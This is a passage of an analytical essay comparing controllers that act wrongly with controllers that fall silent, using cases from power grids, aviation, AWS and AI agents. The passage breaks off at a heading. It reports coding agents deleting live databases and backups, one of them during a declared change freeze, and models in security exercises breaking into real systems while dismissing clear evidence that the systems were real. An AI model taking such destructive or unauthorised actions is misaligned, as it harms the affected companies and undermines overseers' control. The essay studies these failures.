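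NERC's review of the incident described a counter in the data centres' backup systems. The counter switches a centre to backup power after a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and the centre stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the fault recurred several times as equipment tried to restore the line, and each attempt caused a brief dip. One data centre with this setting is no problem for the grid, but dozens in one area turn a minor fault into a sudden surplus of 1,500 MW.

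A larger event followed in February 2025, when a transmission fault in the eastern US grid led data centres to cut 1,800 MW of demand, according to Utility Dive's report on NERC's 2026 reliability review. A separate event that month involved 428 MW.

These data centres did not clearly misoperate. Their controls protected the computers, as the owners intended, and the transfer may have been the right decision for them. It was wrong for the grid, because demand stayed low after the voltage had returned to normal. The solar shutdowns raise a similar question, except that much of the protection turned out to be unnecessary even for the equipment.

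A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage, so load shedding can't correct it. Generators have to reduce their output instead, and high voltage can disconnect some of them, as in Spain. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) describe an alert, planned for early May 2026, that includes essential actions on how companies model, connect and protect large computing loads. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC has also proposed a new category of "computational load entity", which would bring data centres under mandatory standards.

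### One controller copied across a fleet

An error in an AI coordinator, or in one learned controller copied into every device, would affect many devices at once, as these settings do. Shared errors make a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If 1,000 inverters fail independently, each with a chance of 1%, the probability that none fails during a short circuit is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. An engineer who saw all of them keep working could safely conclude that the true failure rate was lower. If they instead share one faulty setting that 1% of short circuits trigger, all of them will keep working 99% of the time, so seeing them do so once is almost no evidence about how they will handle the next short circuit.

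Using several designs limits the size of a loss but makes some loss more likely. Suppose the 1,000 MW fleet has ten designs of 100 MW each, and each design has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance of losing at least one is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single design, but the loss is nearly always 100 MW. This is better for a grid with 500 MW in reserve, which can cover the loss of one design but not of the whole fleet. The benefit depends on the designs failing independently, and using different manufacturers doesn't guarantee that. In the Blue Cut Fire, many manufacturers had misread the same standard.

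After Odessa, a central coordinator could have corrected the setting on every device the same day, though it could have spread a faulty update just as fast. Instead, each owner in Texas had to request the change separately, and many did not.

The inverter cases may also understate what a misoperating coordinator could do. An inverter that shuts down removes only its own output, and in all these cases a short circuit had to occur first. A coordinator can give a wrong order without a short circuit, and the order can do more than switch equipment off. Suppose 1,000 batteries are each supplying 1 MW. If the coordinator goes silent, the grid loses nothing at first if the batteries hold their last order, or 1,000 MW if they stop. If the coordinator wrongly orders them to charge at full power, the grid would be 2,000 MW short, having lost 1,000 MW of supply and gained 1,000 MW of demand.

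## What do real incidents show about harmful commands and lost control?

In real incidents, harmful commands have usually done damage within minutes, on systems that were working normally. Lost control has done serious damage mainly when a disturbance was already under way or when the system couldn't run without its controller. In three incidents, the same controller both gave wrong commands and went silent, which comes close to a fair comparison, and the silence did little harm in all three. However, the largest blackout discussed here, in North America in 2003, developed from a loss of control.

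### Breakers opened in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US Department of Homeland Security alert published two months later. The attackers also disabled some of the equipment operators needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

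The wrong commands caused the outage, and the disabled controls prolonged it. When the alert appeared in February 2016, the three companies had restored power to their customers but were still operating under constraints. Weeks of impaired control therefore did much less harm than a few minutes of wrong commands, but only because the companies had crews who could run substations by hand.

A second attack, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, opened breakers at one transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of its night-time demand, for an hour and a quarter. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, which would have left equipment unprotected while crews restored power. If that had worked, the silent relays might have led to more lasting damage than the open breakers did.

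Neither attack started a cascade. The customers supplied through the opened breakers lost power, and the rest of the grid had enough margin to keep operating.

### Controllers disabled in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, confirms that generation continued. The farms behaved like the power nodes in Korkali and colleagues' Intermediate variant, which keep running on local controls.

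The attackers also had enough access to disrupt generation. According to CERT Polska, losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Wrong commands could therefore have done more harm than silence did, but they probably would not have caused a blackout. In two cases the attack also shut down protection relays. This kind of silence is riskier because a short circuit could have occurred before anyone replaced the relays.

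The same morning, an attack stopped the controllers at a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents, and this time the equipment stopped too. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about 7:00. Recovery work began around 7:30, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant resembled the Vulnerable variant, in which equipment disconnects when its controller fails. A third target, a larger plant with nearly half a million heat customers, escaped serious harm because its security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

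Wrong commands cut off 225,000 customers in Ukraine and silent controllers cut off none in Poland, but this difference partly reflects the attackers' choice of targets. The Ukrainian breakers supplied customers, whereas the Polish farms fed a grid that had other sources. Opening the breakers at all 30 farms would probably have cut off few customers or none.

### One aircraft on two consecutive days

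The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison. Its flight-control software had a function, MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Each command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and if the pilots countered it, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, which silenced MCAS, then adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

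The same aircraft took off the next morning with the same fault and a different crew. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

The same aircraft had the same false sensor reading on two flights, landing when MCAS fell silent and crashing when it kept acting. The comparison is imperfect because the crews differed and the flight that landed had an extra pilot in the cockpit. European regulators later provided better evidence about the effects of a silent MCAS. They tested the aircraft model in flight and reported in 2021 that it was stable even without MCAS. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off if its two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.

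Silencing a misoperating controller helps only if it happens early enough. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX switched off the motor that moved the tail, but by then MCAS had pushed the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast. The crew could not move the tail back by hand. After the motor came back on, MCAS gave another nose-down command, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

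### A relay that did harm when it came back

At 15:15:41 on 25 February 2025, relays in Chile opened both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line that had no fault and was carrying about 1,800 MW from north to south. Every customer on the national grid lost power, and the lost load totaled 11,066 MW, according to the official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

The relays had been partly silent before they misoperated. One of their functions uses a communication link to compare the current at the two ends of the line. A communication module had failed, so this function was inactive in the main set of relays, while a second set with a backup link protected the line. When staff tried to restore the main link, the function restarted and tripped both circuits. Interchile, which owns the line, called the trip unexpected and said it was not yet certain of the cause.

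The backup relays could replace silent ones because either set can open the breakers. For the same reason, they could not stop a wrong trip. A second set makes it more likely that some relay will act during a short circuit, but it also adds another device that can open a healthy line.

*Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025) reports that the grid was following the N-1 criterion, but that criterion covers the loss of one circuit, and this line lost two. The power moved to weaker parallel lines, which disconnected within about 1.6 seconds. That split the country into a northern island with too much generation and a southern one with too little. The south collapsed about four or five seconds after the split, and the north after about four minutes.

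More wrong actions followed the first. Velar, a manager at the national grid coordinator, says that 1,450 MW of generation in the southern island disconnected earlier than expected. Automatic load shedding also disconnected small generators along with customers. For example, disconnecting an area with 10 MW of demand and 8 MW of small solar plants relieves the shortage by only 2 MW. In the coordinator's simulations, the southern island survived when all its protection worked correctly.

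A group of academics led by Claudia Rahmann reached a similar conclusion, Peña reported in *Diario Financiero*. They found that both islands could have survived if every generating unit had stayed connected and the emergency controls had worked as instructed. Some of the failures they identified were failures to act. Renewable plants in the north should have cut their output when the frequency rose, and an automatic scheme for splitting the grid, designed in 2020, had still not been put in place. The coordinator, which commissioned the work, had an interest in a finding that blamed power station owners, because its own conduct was also in question. The regulator charged its board over the blackout in the week the report became public. But the academics also criticised how the coordinator and the regulator worked together.

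The wrong trip was enough to split the grid but probably not to black it out. The blackout took further wrong disconnections, as did the one in Spain and Portugal two months later.

Silence may also have delayed the recovery. Transelec, a large transmission company, lost its monitoring and remote control system when the blackout cut power to its control centre. The backup batteries failed and the generator did not start automatically. According to Transelec's *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN* (2025), staff began starting the generator by hand at 15:20, but the control system was not available again until 17:39, nearly two and a half hours after the blackout.

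Velar says that one of the largest transmission companies lost monitoring for three hours and that this delayed recovery. Transelec denies that its outage delayed recovery, arguing that its staff could operate equipment at the substations and that full supply returned hours after monitoring did.

Restoring 90% of regulated demand, mainly from homes and small businesses, took nine hours. Even if Transelec's outage had stopped all progress while it lasted, it would directly account for only about a quarter of that time. But monitoring also failed at other companies, and several power stations meant to restart the grid could not connect. A government minister quoted by the local news site La Batalla said that service returned to normal within three hours after a similar blackout in 2011 but took more than 18 hours in 2025. The minister partly blamed the monitoring failures. The regulator later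 fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, for failing to maintain backup equipment for their monitoring systems, according to the local broadcaster TVR.

### Automation that deleted its own address records

Automation can cause a similar chain of failures in a purely digital system. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage, and many of its services depend on a database service called DynamoDB. Computers find DynamoDB through records that translate its name into network addresses. On the night of 19 October 2025, the programs that maintain those records deleted all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia.

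AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the error to a late command. One program regularly writes plans for where to send traffic, and three independent copies of a second program carry them out. The failure went as follows:

1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
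3. The first copy finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, and with it every address in the record.

Each copy ran as programmed. The first copy's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the plan took effect. The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked further updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

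If the automation had stopped, the last good addresses would have stayed in place. Service would then have worsened gradually as machines failed and demand changed, because AWS relies on frequent updates. After the event, AWS chose to make the controller silent by switching off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Silent controllers had mixed effects in this event. The programs that manage AWS's rented servers lost contact with them. Servers that were already on kept running normally, but customers could not start new ones. When the database came back, the management programs tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out before finishing. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart some of the programs.

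Another controller then began to misoperate. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, use automatic checks to remove servers that have failed. Some new servers did not yet have working network connections, so the checks alternated between failing and passing, and the automation removed healthy capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which AWS says resolved the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m.

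As with MCAS, the controller did harm while it acted on false readings, and little or none after someone silenced it. Silencing it was safe because most of the removed servers were healthy. If many had really failed during those four and a half hours, the load balancers might have kept sending traffic to them.

The support website's failure is a small example of the same difference. Its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond successfully. Instead, the system returned invalid responses, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

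### Two costly silences

The 2003 blackout began to develop while the alarms in one control room weren't working. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14 on 14 August. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. In computing terms, the failure was fail-silent, and the absence of alarms looked like normal operation.

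Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. None was carrying more than its rated limit, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected another line because it registered the line's heavy flow and low voltage as a short circuit. The cascade was essentially over by 16:13. About 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load lost power, which took up to four days to return in parts of the United States.

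The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before that fourth line opened could have prevented the blackout. By the earlier formula, the missing response accounted for about 60,300 MW of the lost load. The alarms had been silent for 112 minutes when the fourth line opened, not much longer than the average control-centre outage of 77 minutes in 2020–2024. The silence mattered because three lines failed during it, but it was not the only cause, since a relay's wrong trip set off the final cascade.

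On 28 August 2023, a computer failed at NATS, which runs most of Britain's air-traffic control. It had received a flight plan containing two different places with the same name, and its software could not work out the aircraft's route through British airspace. As designed, it shut itself down rather than pass wrong data to air-traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down, so both were off within 20 seconds.

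Staff had four hours of stored flight data and then had to enter plans by hand, so NATS limited the number of flights. The system resumed after about six hours. Nobody was hurt, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review.

If the software had guessed at the route and carried on, controllers might have received a plan that the aircraft would not follow. They would probably have noticed the discrepancy, and nearly all the other flights would have operated normally. Guessing would most likely have caused much less disruption than the shutdown, but it carried a small risk of an accident. Software that set aside the single faulty plan and processed the rest would have avoided both the shutdown and that risk.

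### AI agents with access to live systems

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves, have also damaged live systems through their own commands. Somebody had given these agents access, whereas in the 2026 security tests AI models broke into outside companies' systems.

The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command to the cloud provider Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by about 27 April. Railway's system had carried out such commands immediately, with no way to undo them, but Railway has since changed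 that.

Reports differ on how long the incident lasted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the founder, Crane, describes a "30-hour timeline". That phrase may be the source of Computing's figure, but it doesn't necessarily mean the service was down for all 30 hours.

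Similar incidents happened before and after. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though its user had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, and the premiere had to be postponed (TechRadar, *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*).

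In December 2025, an AWS tool that tracks customers' spending was unavailable for 13 hours in one region. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blames user error, specifically wrongly set access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can choose a harmful command and excessive permissions can let it through, but they differ on which to call the cause.

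In all these cases, an agent that stopped would have left a task unfinished and the data intact. The databases could run without the agent, so its silence would have done almost no harm. The same would not be true of an AI coordinator that a grid relied on from minute to minute. Each incident also involved a single company, and none spread through a physical network, so they are evidence that agents issue destructive commands but not that such commands cause cascades.

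### The incidents compared

The last column of the table is a judgement based on tests or official findings for the 737 MAX and the Polish farms, and on what the same relays did earlier in Chile. It is less certain for the other incidents.

| Incident | Command or loss | What the system did next | Damage | Recovery | Likely effect of the opposite failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | False orders to open breakers; loss of remote control | Customers lost supply, without a cascade | 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours | Silence alone: little, with crews available |
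| Ukraine, 2016 | False orders at one substation | Part of Kyiv lost supply, without a cascade | About 200 MW | 75 minutes | Silence alone: little that night |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Loss of remote control | Generation continued | No loss of supply | Supply needed none | False shutdown: lost output on a stable grid |
| Polish heat plant, 2025 | Loss of local controllers | Turbine shut down | No loss of supply to customers | Began after about half an hour | Wrong commands: possible damage to equipment |
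| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Repeated nose-down commands | Two aircraft crashed | 346 deaths | US grounding of 20 months | Early silence: probably a safe flight |
| Chile, 2025 | Wrong trip of two circuits | Grid split and collapsed | 11,066 MW | 90% of regulated demand in 9 hours | Silence: little, with backup relays working |
| AWS, 2025 | Deletion of address records | Dependent services failed; backlogs grew | Many services in one region | About 14.5 hours | Halted automation: gradual decline |
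| North America, 2003 | Loss of alarms | Operators did not respond to line failures | 61,800 MW | Up to four days in parts of the US | False alarms: probably much less |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | Loss of flight-plan processing | Staff entered plans by hand | More than 700,000 passengers | About six hours for the system | Wrong plan: probably little, with a small accident risk |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Deletion of database and backups | The company lost its live data | One company and its customers | Data back in about three days | Silence: an unfinished task |

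Recovery time doesn't distinguish harmful commands from lost control. An opened breaker is easy to close again if somebody can reach it, which is why Ukraine restored power in hours. But deleted data may be impossible to restore, and an aircraft crash can't be undone. Controllers can stay silent for weeks without much harm, as they did in Ukraine, or their silence can let a cascade develop that takes days to repair.

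### What a list of incidents can't show

Investigators write long reports about failures that did great damage, so a list drawn from those reports leaves out most silent failures and most misoperations. Suppose a grid has 1,000 silent failures and 100 misoperations a year, and that 1% of the silent failures and 10% of the misoperations do enough damage to be investigated. The list would contain ten of each, so the two would look equally dangerous, although a misoperation was ten times as likely to do serious damage. If the grid had 5,000 silent failures instead, the list would contain 50 of them and ten misoperations, and silent failures would look five times as dangerous.

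Correcting for this requires a count of the harmless cases. NERC has such a count for control centres, so the 262 outages without loss of supply are more informative about brief controller silences than the 2003 blackout is. NERC also counts relay misoperations, most of which do little damage. No comparable count exists for coding agents, whose failures often become public because a customer posts about them online.

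Very large events can also dominate any total. Three incidents in the table have a loss in megawatts, totaling about 73,000 MW. The 2003 blackout accounts for 85% of that, which makes silent controllers look far worse than wrong commands, but it is the only one of the three losses attributed to silence.

Harmful events can also go unrecorded. Staff at the Polish heat plant first assumed that contractors had made a mistake, and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events that day. Without those events, the shutdown might have stayed in the plant's own records as human error.

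The opposite mistake is to blame AI without evidence. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in November 2026, the US Homeland Security secretary suggested on television that AI was responsible. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reports that Microsoft and Chase blamed software bugs, while the FAA blamed a flood of data that destabilised old equipment. The government and the companies found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, so these outages don't belong in the table. Companies also have reasons to play down AI's part. Amazon says only one of several recent incidents at its online store involved AI tools, and AI was not the cause, but outsiders can't easily check such statements.

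Even the three cases in which the same controller both misoperated and went silent involve some selection bias. The Lion Air crew and the AWS engineers silenced a controller because it was already doing harm and they believed they could manage without it. In Chile, backup relays were working while the main ones were partly silent. People seldom switch off a controller they urgently need, so these cases probably make silence look safer than it would be if controllers went silent at random.

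## Why do learned controllers tend to act wrongly instead of stopping?

Learned controllers tend to act wrongly instead of stopping because training produces a function that returns some action for every input, even inputs unlike anything in the training data. Training also seldom rewards a controller for declining to act. Some designers have built in a way to stop, but stopping can also do harm, as it did when robotaxis stalled during a San Francisco power cut.

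### A policy always returns an action

Engineers call the function a policy. In many learned controllers it is a neural network that turns measurements into one score per action. Suppose a controller can raise a power station's output, lower it or hold it. A formula called softmax converts the scores $f_k$ into probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The controller then takes the most probable action. The three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a third or more, even if a broken meter is sending nonsense. The controller picks "hold" only when that is the most probable action, so "hold" does not signal uncertainty.

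Conventional programs can have the same gap. TenneT's balancing controller spent 44 hours issuing orders based on a frozen reading. But an engineer who writes a program by hand can decide what it should do with input it can't process, and the British flight-plan software shut itself down because it was programmed to do so in that case. A trained network has no such response unless someone adds an output for it and trains the network when to use it.

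### Confidence far from the training data

An obvious remedy is to make the controller stop whenever its highest probability is low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this can fail for a very common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof goes as follows:

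1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a straight-line function of the input.
2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one never re-enters it. Because there are finitely many, the path eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the score of action $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. One action has the steepest slope, so its lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and its probability approaches 1.

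The last step requires that no two actions have the same slope $v_k$ in the region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

Suppose a controller has learned to choose between "hold" and "lower output" from excess flows of up to 40 MW on a line, and the score for lowering output exceeds the score for holding by $x - 2$, where $x$ is the excess in tens of megawatts. An excess of 30 MW gives "lower output" a probability of 73%, and 40 MW gives it 88%. If a faulty meter reports 120 MW, three times the largest excess in the training data, the probability rises to 99.995%, even though this reading is the least reliable of the three.

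Hein and colleagues also tested image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that recognises handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Even without scaling, a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images.

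The theorem applies less directly to grid controllers because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and a designer can clip every reading to a plausible range. Clipping only partly solves the problem. When Hein and colleagues forced scaled noise images back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images. The theorem also concerns choices between categories, whereas many controllers output a set-point and have no confidence score. By the same reasoning, a set-point from a ReLU network with no limit on its output will usually keep rising or falling in a straight line as the input grows, until it reaches the equipment's limit.

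High confidence doesn't make an action wrong, either, and a misleading input can resemble the training data. TenneT's frozen reading of 723 MW was an ordinary value, as are the readings in a well-made false data injection, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss both.

Some designs become less confident on inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples, give all categories nearly equal probability there. They also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise, which cut average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26% without raising the error rate on normal images. Scaling the input far enough still made those networks overconfident. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*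 (2023) proves that adding a specially constructed category prevents this, because it dominates the original ones far from the data. A controller could treat that category as a sign that it has no reliable answer.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A controller can also act wrongly in a new situation by competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from capability misgeneralisation, in which a policy acts incompetently.

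Suppose training rewards a controller for keeping customers supplied, and in every training scenario trouble starts with heavy flow on one old line. The controller may learn to keep that line lightly loaded, which gets the same reward in training. If the owner later replaces the line with a stronger one, heavy flow there becomes harmless, but the controller would keep moving generation away from it and may overload other lines. It would have no reason to stop, because it would still be meeting the goal it learned.

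*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated such failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The agents had trained on a wide variety of generated games, meant to encourage general skills, but still failed on slightly modified versions. More varied training helped, but greater competence may not, because a planner that predicts consequences better will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

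The usual training objective, average reward, can allow this. Suppose the old line causes the trouble in 99.9% of training scenarios, and a controller with the wrong goal loses 100 points in each of the others. The average loss is only 0.1 points, which training may never correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. In this example the worst-case regret is 100 points, a much larger error for training to correct. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under the average-reward objective but not under the regret objective. In simple simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

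### When guessing pays

Scoring can teach a model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models produce plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such scoring is never to abstain.

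A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and an overconfident network would pass the threshold even on nonsense input.

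*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing overall performance, particularly in larger models. Models' guessing is therefore at least partly a result of how they are trained.

These studies concern question answering, whereas a grid controller usually learns from the effects of its actions on a simulated grid. The same incentive arises if the simulation has no operator to take over. Declining to act then leaves an overload unaddressed, which may score worse than a doubtful attempt to fix it.

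### From competitions to adversarial tests

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which participants' programs operate a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, which lasted six weeks from May 2019. Programs had to operate a grid for several days in five-minute steps and scored points for spare capacity on the lines. The organisers then tested them on ten secret scenarios. Entrants used hand-written rules and search as well as learning.

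The competitions soon moved to larger grids. The 2019 grid had 20 lines and five generators, and the 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One track in 2020 tested robustness. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) found that agents became more robust when they trained against an opponent, a program that attacks the grid during the simulation.

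Learned controllers can keep acting while doing badly under attack. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for 12 variants of an agent that changes how lines connect at substations. On a 14-bus grid with an opponent, none completed an episode, and on average they survived less than 5% of the time steps. They still used between 8 and 13 different switching actions on average. These figures don't separate the harm done by the agents' own actions from the harm the opponent would have done under any controller.

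*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent for relieving overloaded lines, also on a 14-bus grid. A second learned program searched for disturbances to the observations that would make the agent fail. All three measures of the agent's robustness then fell below 30%. This is a worst case, since ordinary meter faults aren't selected to make the agent fail.

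### Language-model agents in grid engineering

Language-model agents do much better on small, well-defined problems. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, gave agents 41 types of task, such as choosing relay settings and scheduling a battery. A program recalculated the physics of each solution and gave no credit for a convincing explanation. The two strongest agents met every hard constraint in 40 of 41 public tasks and in all 41 new ones, so the benchmark leaves little room for later models to improve.

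Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending partly on the software that connected them to the task. One model scored 0.78 with one program and 0.44 with another. The cheaper models' errors included a short-circuit current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the charge limits.

The benchmark also gives some direct evidence on acting versus stopping. With the program that produced the lower scores, wrong answers accounted for nearly all the lost points, and only one submission was empty. But the tasks asked for an answer and gave no credit for declining, so this may reflect the scoring as much as the models. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) penalises an agent for reporting an unsafe grid as safe, which makes a confident guess less attractive.

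*PowerBench* (2026) reports that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the agent had found the evidence it needed, so more data would not have prevented them.

In *PowerDAG* (2026), agents answered 150 requests for analysis of local distribution grids. With the full system, success on the first attempt ranged from 13% for the weakest model to 98% for the strongest. If an earlier step is missing, a tool can fail silently, and the agent may then carry on with incomplete results and give a wrong answer. Removing the supervision that deals with this problem lowered success by up to 23 percentage points.

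By contrast, an agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reported its failures. Its task was to repair test grids that violated their operating limits. It succeeded in 61.5% of cases on a 14-bus grid, 46.2% on 30 buses and 23.1% on 57 buses, where it often ran out of permitted steps. (These percentages would fit 8, 6 and 3 successes in 13 cases, so the samples may be small.) When it failed, the system listed the remaining violations instead of inventing a repair, because its designers had a separate program recalculate the results.

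### What authority does AI have in control rooms?

Learned systems have little independent authority over grids so far. Trashchenkov wrote in June 2026 that work on language-model agents for power systems was almost entirely experimental. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark developed with major transmission operators, says that simulators must become more realistic before learned controllers can move towards deployment.

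Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. Bad advice from a support tool can still cause a misoperation, but the operator has a chance to reject it first. Controllers that already act without human approval, such as relays and automatic generation control, mostly follow conventional programs.

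### Models that discounted true evidence

The clearest recent evidence that advanced models may continue when they should stop comes from computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

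| Model | How it treated the evidence | What made it stop, or might have |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite clear signs that they were real | In reruns, only unambiguous evidence |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and at first wrongly concluded that it was a copy | It stopped when it recognised the mistake, but continued in most reruns |
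| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | In reruns, signs that the attack was unauthorised made it continue much less often |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Unlike TenneT's controller, which had false data and could not detect the error, these models had accurate data but found reasons to dismiss it. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that working on a task for a long time had biased how the model interpreted new evidence. A coordinator several hours into a grid plan might likewise treat a real overload as a meter fault.

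The comparison is limited because the exercises instructed the models to attack a target, and the models ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

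Models also sometimes make mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

A controller that is right 97% of the time and decides every five minutes makes eight or nine wrong decisions a day. Real grid controllers might do better, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, and a grid controller mostly reads numbers.

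### The robotaxis that stopped

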